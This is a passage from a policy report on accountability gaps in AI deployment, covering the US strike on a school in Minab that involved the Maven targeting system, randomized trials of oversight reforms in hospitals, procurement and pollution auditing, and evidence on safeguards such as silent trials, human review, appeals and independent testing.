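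The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the soccer pitch was already visible from space. Their age would then not fully explain the mistake, because a careful look at them might have raised doubts.

The military should have had other chances to catch the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, describes the usual procedure for a target chosen in advance. Military lawyers scrutinize a list of potential targets kept by US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. Human reviewers then check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established publicly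 whether they asked for this at Minab.

Commanders can also request *target vetting*, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command requested it, although one former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Even an internet search might have helped, since the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

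According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the UN mission found that US forces had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts from US officials do not mention this intelligence. If the finding is right, planners relied on a second piece of unchecked information as well as the old database entry. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

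### How Maven spread, and what it did at Minab

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, describes US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer said afterward computer vision had helped identify the targets, the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

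Two years later, Maven helped plan the opening of a war. The system, which had Anthropic's Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for additional checks.

The missiles at Minab hit the building that planners had chosen, but the record misidentified that building. Critics of Maven often cite its accuracy at recognizing objects, which has little bearing on this mistake. Air Force Times quotes Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are too old to describe the current software.

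Central Command's staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore probably feasible before the war, but neither the government nor Palantir had ensured that it existed.

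This resembles the contractual gap that Hart and colleagues described, although the buyer and vendor had close ties. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. Everyday contact between the two organizations evidently did not ensure that every user knew the software's limits.

### Human error or too much trust in AI

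The published accounts emphasize different causes, partly because they come from people with different information and interests.

| Who gave the account | Main explanation | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Former military officials and others, to Albergotti in March | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school; AI was not to blame | They spoke less than three weeks after the strike, and partly described usual practice |
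| Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry, to Bloomberg in September, as summarized by Torpey | Bad intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on Maven | They were anonymous, and the inquiry's report was unpublished |
| Palantir, to Bloomberg | The government was responsible for the data | The company has a commercial interest in the answer |
| The UN mission, in September, as reported by Ynetnews | US forces did not verify the target and acted recklessly | The mission had no access to Iran |

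The first two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The database was wrong long before anyone entered the site into Maven, so Maven did not create the error. But relying on software to catch an error it wasn't designed to catch is also a human error. Albergotti's sources described how the false record arose, and Bloomberg's described both that and why nobody caught it.

Whether staff would have checked the site more carefully without Maven is still disputed. Investigators could get some evidence by comparing targets that staff prepared with and without the software, but nobody has published such a comparison. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake because it can scan far more information than a team of analysts. Palantir's new functions lend his argument some support. More use of AI might therefore have prevented the strike, if someone had asked for this particular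 check.

EconoTimes quotes David Petraeus, a retired general, as believing that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person could have relied too much on AI. The students in Skitka's flight experiments made the final decision themselves and still followed bad advice from the automated aid.

### Cuts to the civilian-protection staff

In 2023, the Pentagon set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help commanders avoid harming civilians and learn from cases in which they did. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the cuts that followed. The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and the Pentagon stopped work on a database for tracking civilian harm. Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people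 to one, according to its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper. Bloomberg reported that staffing for such teams across the department had fallen by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people.

None of these people reviewed the Minab site before the launch. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take one person about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Ten people sharing the work would each need about 17 hours.

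The center developed an AI assistant to make up some of the difference. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent, which would reduce a ten-minute check to about 18 seconds. That figure does not measure the accuracy of the assessments.

The cuts removed people who might have caught the error, but the evidence does not establish that the cuts caused the strike. The false entry had survived for years before the cuts, including a period when the center was growing. The center may also have had little power. Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon pushed him out, said that it had little or no influence on operations or insight into them. A current defense official told The Intercept that the department's leaders would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. Both are critics of the cuts,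 so their doubts about what a larger center could have done carry some weight.

### What distance explains

The deaths at the school followed from an outdated record, weak checks before the strike and an earlier decision to cut staff. Distance explains some of these better than others.

In the case of the outdated record, the analyst's note reached neither the commanders nor the people who built the list of targets for the strike. The gap was between two computer systems, and removing a level of management would not have connected them, so this is not a clear case of informational distance. Delayed software and a shortage of skilled people are more obvious causes. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Distance from consequences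 may still help explain why the database went unrepaired for so long. In an ordinary year, an outdated entry did Pentagon officials no harm, and the people it endangered had no say in the budget.

Contractual distance may have contributed to the weak checks, since some users misunderstood what they could expect of a product that another organization had built. Time pressure is at least as plausible a cause, though it came from a different source than in the Patriot shootdowns. The Patriot operators who killed the Tornado crew had a minute to act because they believed a missile was coming at them. The Minab compound had been in the database for years, but the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for checking it. Shanahan thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

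Distance from consequences fits the staff cuts best. The department saved money and positions, while the added risk fell mainly on civilians in other countries. Informational distance explains the cuts poorly, because current and former officials had warned reporters about them, and one said the result could be "wanton killing". Organizational distance is no better, because earlier leaders of the same department, who were just as far from Minab, had created the center. As in the Australian case, the number of management levels stayed about the same while the priorities changed.

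Distance from consequences is only part of the explanation. The leaders who set up the center did not live with the consequences of civilian deaths either, yet they chose to pay for oversight. Professional duty, the law or political pressure must have motivated them, and any of these can weaken when the leadership changes.

### Why the public evidence is thin

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation into the Minab strike in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) described another Bloomberg story, which said senior officials meant to withhold the Pentagon's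 report until after the congressional elections. The report was still unpublished in late October, and no release has come to light since the November vote. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what part Maven played, but the Pentagon had not answered publicly by September.

Without the report, outsiders depend on anonymous officials, who choose what to disclose. These officials may emphasize the software's role to protect Central Command, or the analysts' role to protect the Maven program. The Royal Commission in Australia was able to test such claims against emails and sworn testimony.

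Few of the totals needed to turn a count of errors into a rate are public, either. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association, and maintained that all were legitimate. Admiral Cooper said in May that US forces had used 13,629 munitions and that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. Dividing one by 13,629 would measure how often the military investigates, not how often it errs. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran in which civilians were reportedly harmed. By contrast, the Defense Science Board knew how many friendly aircraft had flown and how many Patriot had shot down, because a military keeps track of its own aircraft and pilots.

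To calculate an error rate for Maven, researchers would need even more information, including how many targets it recommended, how many of those targets people rejected, and how often later review found that a target was wrongly listed in the database. They would need the same figures for strikes planned without it. Minab became known because so many children died there, so it has the same selection problem as the other scandals. A strike on a wrongly listed warehouse that was empty at night might never lead to an investigation.

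Near misses would be informative, but they usually stay hidden too. Torpey mentions one that the press reported in September. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely indicated the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran.

The people affected can do little to fill these gaps. Robodebt's victims could appeal to a tribunal and eventually to a court, but a family in Minab has no comparable way to challenge a target before a strike or demand the file afterward. Even well-organized outsiders struggle to report harm. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command, which covers the region, and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told the group to send its evidence to the Civilian Protection Center of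 Excellence, which by then had nine employees.

The UN mission could investigate on behalf of such families, but with severe limits. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times about the strike and got no reply. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council in September that the mission also had no access to Iran, as UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records. Its report on both the war and Iran's repression of protesters relied on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, photographs, video, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government. Hossain said fear of reprisals had kept other witnesses from coming forward.

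## Randomized trials of ways to reconnect decisions and consequences

The strongest causal evidence on remedies comes mostly from outside AI. Researchers in several countries have sent executives to hospital wards, freed government buyers from prior checks, changed who pays pollution auditors, or helped citizens complain, choosing at random who got the change. Apart from chance differences, random assignment makes the groups similar in money, size and skill, which none of the surveys or investigations could do. Applying the results to AI requires a further assumption, which differs from trial to trial.

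### Sending executives to the wards

Many hospitals ask senior managers to visit wards, hoping that managers who see a problem will be more willing and able to fix it. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested such visits in the United States. They drew a random sample of 92 hospitals, then randomly chose 24 for an 18-month program that began in January 2005. Chief executives and other senior managers watched work in a unit such as the emergency department for 30 minutes to two hours at a time. Some also held meetings where staff could raise safety concerns. The managers then decided which problems to tackle and who would be responsible for each.

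Before and after the program, nurses rated from 1 to 5 how much quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 units that had the program and stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar units at other hospitals. After adjustment for starting scores, hospital size and other factors, the program lowered ratings by 0.17 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

Tucker and Singer suspect managers raised hopes and then disappointed them. The average unit identified 19 problems and acted on 11. In one emergency department, the manager spent an entire meeting having staff rank problems by importance, which left no time to discuss solutions, and the unit solved none of the problems. A safety officer at another hospital said the program made staff more aware of problems, and that an unresolved problem became "a bone of contention".

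Some units did improve. Ratings rose more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones that staff could fix within 30 days, and where senior managers took responsibility for more of the problems. At one hospital, executives saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once and moved the work to a larger room. Solving the problems with the highest scores for severity and frequency made no detectable difference to ratings.

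These associations are weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text equates a rise of 27 percentage points in the share of easy fixes with one point on the rating scale. In the paper's regression, one point corresponds to a rise from 0 to 100 percent, so the correct figure is 0.27 points. For senior managers' responsibility, the corresponding figure is 0.18, not 0.79. The units also chose which problems to tackle, and those that were already better run may have found quick repairs easier to arrange. The result on easy fixes comes from only 24 units in eight hospitals.

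The fall in ratings is also hard to interpret. Hospitals would not share data on safety incidents, so Tucker and Singer had to rely on nurses' opinions. A nurse who has just helped list 19 hazards may give a lower rating even if the ward is no more dangerous than before. But an earlier study of a similar program had clinical data, and it found no benefit to patients either.

Visits worked better in a Latin American bank with 79 branches. *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around* (Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran, 2019) experimentally varied when a senior manager visited branches and found that sales productivity rose by 10 percent around a visit. Bank staff can sell more by working harder, but nurses who need a larger medication room depend more on what the visitor does afterward.

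The AI equivalent is an executive who regularly watches nurses use the sepsis score. For the visits to help, the executive must be able to change what the nurses complain about. A hospital may need only weeks to change who receives alerts, but it may need the vendor to fix a fault in the model. The executive would also notice false alarms more easily than patients the score missed. An executive who learned about the score only from visits might therefore raise the alert threshold to help the nurses, which could cause the score to miss more patients with sepsis.

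Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* advises organizations to act on the problems they know about and build the capacity to solve more, instead of producing large numbers of reports.

### Giving local buyers more freedom

Another way to shorten organizational distance is to let local staff choose what they use. The closest trial involved much simpler products than AI. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) describes this trial, which was run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers who bought everyday supplies, such as paper and pens, for public offices. These officers normally needed approval for each payment from a monitor in the accountant general's office, who could ask for more documents or delay approval.

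The researchers randomly assigned the officers to four groups. The first received more autonomy, including cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand. The second could earn bonuses for good value, the third got both changes, and the fourth continued as before.

Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid for comparable goods by 9 percent, with no loss of quality. Bonuses alone had little effect on average, and adding them to autonomy did not clearly lower prices further.

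These averages cover officers with very different monitors, some of whom tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Autonomy saved the most money among officers with these slow monitors, while bonuses lowered prices only for officers whose monitors approved purchases promptly. This makes sense because a bonus for good value is little use to an officer if someone else decides when the supplier gets paid, and there is less to gain from bypassing a monitor who is already prompt.

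VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the trial, concludes that elaborate checks before purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It recommends more autonomy with rigorous audits after purchase. It warns that greater freedom might attract dishonest people to the job, an effect that might appear only after a trial ends.

The committee or procurement office that has to approve an AI purchase corresponds to the Punjab monitor. Letting a ward or benefits office bypass it would help only if local staff can judge what they are buying. Anyone can compare two packs of paper, but a ward manager can't tell from a vendor's demonstration how many septic patients a score will miss. A bad choice of AI tool can also harm people outside the office. Overpaying for pens wastes the office's own budget, but the city employee who picked a free transcription tool put residents' private information at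 risk.

Audits after purchase are also riskier with AI, since a system can harm patients before an auditor arrives. A hospital could let a ward choose its software but reduce that risk by hiding the scores from clinicians until someone has tested them on local patients, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model.

The Punjab results are mainly a reason to examine what reviewers do before removing them. If a hospital's AI committee has delayed 30 purchases and changed none of them, wards may do better without it. But if the committee has rejected products for lack of performance data, the wards would have to take over that check. Similarly, paying a ward manager a bonus for fewer missed cases can't achieve much if head office controls the alert threshold.

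### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

The largest effects on honest reporting come from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state had the legal power to close a factory that broke the rules and ban an auditor who cheated, but many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, because a typical audit sold for about 24,000 rupees, while doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000.

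For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a new system with four parts, each of which would be fairly easy to imitate for a purchased sepsis score.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for a sepsis score |
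|---|---|
| The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random | A regulator assigns the auditor, and neither the vendor nor the hospital has a say |
| A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work | A common fund pays enough for a full test on the hospital's own records |
| Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the readings, without warning | A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests |
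| From the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more | Auditors whose results survive the repeat test earn more |

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the other plants. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors had also placed 73 percent of the plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19 percent. This clustering suggests that auditors made up readings, presumably choosing values just under the limit because very low ones were more likely to attract attention.

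Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as meeting the standard. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

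Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors could still attract business with a reputation for leniency.

Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the other three changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) at the plants under the new system, relative to the others. The timing suggests that the extra pay made auditors more honest, but no group of plants continued with only the first three changes, so this comparison is weaker than the main result.

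Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

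Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. About one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty in the year before the trial. Honest audits of AI would similarly change vendors' products only to the extent that a bad result had consequences for the vendor, such as losing a contract.

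Applying the Gujarat result to AI requires two other assumptions. One is that a second auditor could repeat the measurement. The engineers used the same standard procedures as the auditors, but two teams testing a sepsis score would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis. The other is that dishonesty is the main problem. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke and had reasons not to. Changing who pays an AI auditor won't reveal a fault that the auditor lacks the skill or data to find.

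The hospital should not choose the auditor either, because an executive who approved the purchase has a reason to prefer a favorable report, much as the factory owner did.

### Complaints in public and in private

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether complaints about polluting plants in China matter even if the authorities already know about the problem. The government automatically monitors 24,620 major polluting plants and publishes their hourly emissions, but a third still broke the limits in 2019. The researchers randomly assigned plants to different kinds of complaint or to none. For eight months, whenever a plant in a complaint group broke a limit, volunteers complained the next day, either privately to the regulator or the company, or publicly on the social media platform Weibo.

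Public complaints cut violations by more than 60 percent compared with no complaints, while private complaints with essentially the same wording cut them by about 25 percent. The researchers also added ten likes and shares to randomly chosen public posts, which otherwise attracted fewer than one on average. Regulators became 40 percent more likely to reply to these complaints and about 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant.

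The complaints showed regulators that people were angry, and publicity made it riskier to do nothing. They did not reveal hidden violations, because the regulators had all the emissions data from the start. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* suggests that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth to avoiding unrest. In this report's terms, the complaints mainly reduced the regulators' distance from consequences. They also did not seem to make regulators neglect other plants. The researchers varied the share of plants in the complaint groups from city to city and found no sign that pollution had moved to the plants nobody complained about.

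The equivalent for AI is a complaint system where anyone can read the complaints and see whether the agency has replied. It would work only if people knew that an AI system had affected them and the authorizer minded bad publicity. The second condition can't be assumed, since Robodebt continued through almost three years of bad publicity. One difference is that the Chinese regulators were judging somebody else's factory, while the Australian minister was defending his own department's program and its promised savings. Public complaints may therefore work better if they go to a body that did not authorize the system.

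Giving people information and asking them to apply pressure locally has a poorer record. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, randomly selected some of 187 rural health centers in Uganda for a community monitoring program. Residents learned their rights as patients and how their local center was performing, then met with its staff to agree on improvements. The researchers followed the centers and 7,288 households for up to 20 months. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction rose slightly, but residents put little or no extra pressure on health workers. On average, use of the centers, child mortality and other health outcomes did not change significantly.

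A similar program in Uganda about ten years earlier had greatly reduced child deaths. Raffler and colleagues think much of the difference arose because health in Uganda had improved by the time of their trial. In their trial, child mortality did fall in the areas where it had been highest. Other trials of this approach have also had mixed results, including one that found no health benefits in either of the two countries where it ran.

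The program put health workers under pressure for problems that were partly beyond their control, such as shortages of drugs and staff. An AI version might invite benefit claimants to meet with caseworkers and discuss the local error rate. Caseworkers could perhaps explain decisions better and check more files, but they couldn't rewrite the software. Expecting much more from such meetings assumes that caseworkers can fix the fault or pass the pressure on to those above them. Otherwise the meetings could turn caseworkers into a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for a system they have little control over.

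Pressure on authorizers themselves has also produced mixed results. Grossman and Michelitch (2018) studied 20 Ugandan district governments between the elections of 2011 and 2016. A local organization scored every politician's performance each year but publicized the scores only for a randomly chosen group. Those politicians performed better only where they faced real competition for their seats, and public services still did not improve. Publishing an AI system's error rate might likewise do little if the minister responsible has a safe seat, or if it changes only the minister's own work.

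### Trials that involve AI

No published trial appears to have randomly varied how far an AI system's authorizer was from its users, or who bore the consequences of its errors. The closest is an August 2024 experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in the 2026 paper *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. It covered 647 randomly selected customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, and answered the rest themselves. Workers in the other group had no AI agent.

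*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) can show what happened when Alibaba introduced the agent, but not whether one way of supervising it was better than another. A second experiment could usefully have tested the pay rules. Alibaba paid workers for each suitable chat whether or not the AI handled it, so the company could have offered a randomly chosen group of supervisors a bonus for catching the agent's mistakes.

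Other recent experiments on AI governance are further removed from real organizations. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) compares responses from four organizational positions, ranging from enterprise executive to owner of a single system, to problems such as a possible racial or other disparity in lending. A language model played all four roles and produced all 120 answers. The model had no career at stake and no contact with borrowers, so its answers can suggest questions for a trial with real managers but can't replace one.

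*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) tests rules given to AI agents. Some tasks involved prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for care. On these tasks, replacing a long general procedure with a specific definition of a finished task raised the success rate from 40 to 68 percent. Less capable models did not benefit from comprehensive procedures, and the paper recommends simple checks for them, such as confirming that the agent saved a record. The tests did not vary who chose the agent or who would hear about its failures.

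A trial that varied these things would need many sites. The Gujarat researchers had 473 plants and still could not test the parts of their reform separately. A group of 20 hospitals could probably test only one change at a time, for instance by sending the executives of ten randomly chosen hospitals a monthly count of the sepsis cases their software had missed. An outside team would have to count the missed cases at all 20, so that a hospital could not improve its result by recording fewer.

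## Evidence on safeguards used in AI deployments

Hospitals and government agencies rarely apply the reforms from those trials to AI. They rely on other safeguards, such as test runs, human reviewers and public registers. Researchers have seldom compared places that use a given safeguard with similar places that don't.

Many studies of these safeguards measure compliance, for example by counting the agencies that have published a required statement. Others measure whether a safeguard detects errors, such as septic patients whom a risk score misses. Very few measure whether it reduces harm, for example by lowering the number of patients who receive antibiotics late. The difference matters because an agency can publish every required document while its system keeps making the same mistakes.

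### Test runs before launch

In a *silent trial*, a hospital runs a model on its current patients but hides the predictions from the people treating them. Staff later compare the predictions with the patients' outcomes. Mass General Brigham tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way. A silent trial reduces informational distance because executives can see local results before anyone relies on the model, which makes them less dependent on the vendor's figures.

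Testing a model on live data avoids a timing error that old records can introduce. In an old record, a blood test may be listed under the time a nurse drew the sample, even though the result reached the computer an hour later. A model tested on that record would seem to give earlier warnings than it could on a real ward.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists could not see the AI's output, so it could not delay care or lead them to rely on it. The researchers reviewed the output afterward and used it to choose settings and prepare safety documents. Because the trial did not change patients' care, local governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation.

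A silent trial needs enough sick patients to be informative. If a model flags 60 of the first 100 patients who develop sepsis, the share it would flag in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. If 4 percent of patients develop sepsis, a hospital has to run the model on 2,500 patients to get 100 cases and about 10,000 to halve the margin of error. A large hospital group can do that in weeks, but a small rural hospital might need years.

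*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) surveyed these hospital trials worldwide and found huge variation in methods and measures and a lack of clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice. It is therefore unclear how often a poor result in a silent trial stops a launch.

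Most hospitals buy AI products from outside, but little published advice covers how to choose them. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 sets of recommendations for governing AI in health care. Only six covered how to evaluate and select an outside product, while 16 or 17 covered each of the other topics, such as monitoring. Much of the advice also assumed the staff and money of a large academic hospital.

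To learn what happens once nurses respond to the alerts, which a silent trial cannot show, a hospital can switch the model on for a randomly chosen half of its patients or wards and compare them with the other half. MetroHealth did this with its sepsis alerts, and Alibaba ran a similar test of its customer service agent. Such rollouts can measure harm directly, but short ones can miss rare harm. If a faulty model raised the share of patients seriously harmed from 1 percent to 2 percent, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

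US federal rules offer less protection at the pilot stage. As director of the Office of Management and Budget, Vought (2025) set the requirements for high-impact AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Agencies may exempt a pilot from the minimum risk practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People who deal with the system should be able to opt in or out, but only "when possible". A pilot is a good time to look for errors, but the people in it still bear the consequences of those errors, as did the applicants whom Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged.

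### Human review

Many governments require a person to review an algorithm's recommendation or make the final decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them depend on people reliably telling when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly cannot do.

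In Green's view, these policies can even make matters worse. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and attention shifts away from whoever chose the algorithm. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that their reviewers can do the job. The public would be able to examine the justification before the agency goes ahead.

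Green relied on earlier research about how people use algorithms and did not measure results under the 41 policies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a later paper that pooled 106 experiments, gives a better idea of when review helps. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

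Those experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. AI has since overtaken people at many tasks, so reviewers may now add less to average accuracy. They could still be worth having to catch rare, serious errors that barely affect an average. Reviewers will probably catch more of these errors if they have other evidence to compare with the algorithm's output, as the Allegheny County workers did.

An institution can test how well its reviewers catch errors. Airport security software projects images of fake weapons onto some X-rayed bags to check whether screeners notice them. A welfare agency could add files with known errors to caseworkers' queues. If the caseworkers caught only 30 out of 100, the minister would know that having a human make the final decision offered little protection. US rules already require agencies to train and assess the operators of high-impact AI.

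Human review reduces informational distance only if somebody counts the reviewers' corrections and reports them to the authorizer.

### Appeals

Appeals can catch errors that reviewers miss, because affected people often know facts that their files lack. Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, whose insurers must report what happens when they refuse to approve care in advance. KFF, a US health policy research organization, analyzed these reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

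For every 1,000 denials, there were therefore 115 appeals and about 93 reversals. Nobody knows what share of the other 885 denials would have been reversed on appeal. The table shows how the result depends on that share.

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that an appeal would reverse | Denials reversed, per 1,000 | Reversible denials left standing, per 1,000 | Share of reversible denials that appeals corrected |
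|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 44 | 68% |
| 20% | 93 | 177 | 34% |
| 40% | 93 | 354 | 21% |
| 80.7%, as among actual appeals | 93 | 714 | 12% |

If more than about 10.5 percent of unappealed denials are reversible, most reversible denials stand. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But illness and the effort of appealing discourage some of them too, and it would be surprising if fewer than one in ten unappealed denials were reversible.

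A reversed denial is not necessarily an error by an AI system. KFF points out that some requests may have been denied at first only because they lacked the right paperwork. The figures also don't distinguish denials that involved AI from those that didn't.

Appeals do not seem to have fixed the cause of the denials. Insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024, and the share of requests they denied rose from 6.4 percent in 2023 to 7.7 percent in 2024. An insurer that learned from its reversals would presumably approve more such requests the first time. Insurers' distance from the consequences of a denial may explain why they don't. An insurer saves money when nobody appeals a denial, and when it reverses one, it mostly pays what it would have paid anyway.

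An automatic outside check may help. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that among the largest insurers in 2025, those in Medicare Advantage reversed 67 percent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither Medicaid nor the marketplace has the automatic check.

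The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers consider appeals more carefully when they know an outsider may review them next. This explanation is reasonable, but the three programs serve different people under different rules, so the comparison is weak evidence for it. The published data are also hard to interpret, because insurers must report percentages but not counts. An insurer that reports reversing 0 percent of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

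### Independent testing and audits

An independent tester can tell an authorizer what the vendor and the program's managers might prefer to leave out. At the Pentagon, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has this job, and judges whether new weapons work as intended before they reach the forces.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. The number of authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) that cites GAO's auditors. The testing office also lost senior civilians whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining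 staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result.

Oversight is especially limited for weapons that the Pentagon buys through a fast-track route, which skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024, the office received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of these programs. In February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure these programs get any independent oversight.

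Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office in charge of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

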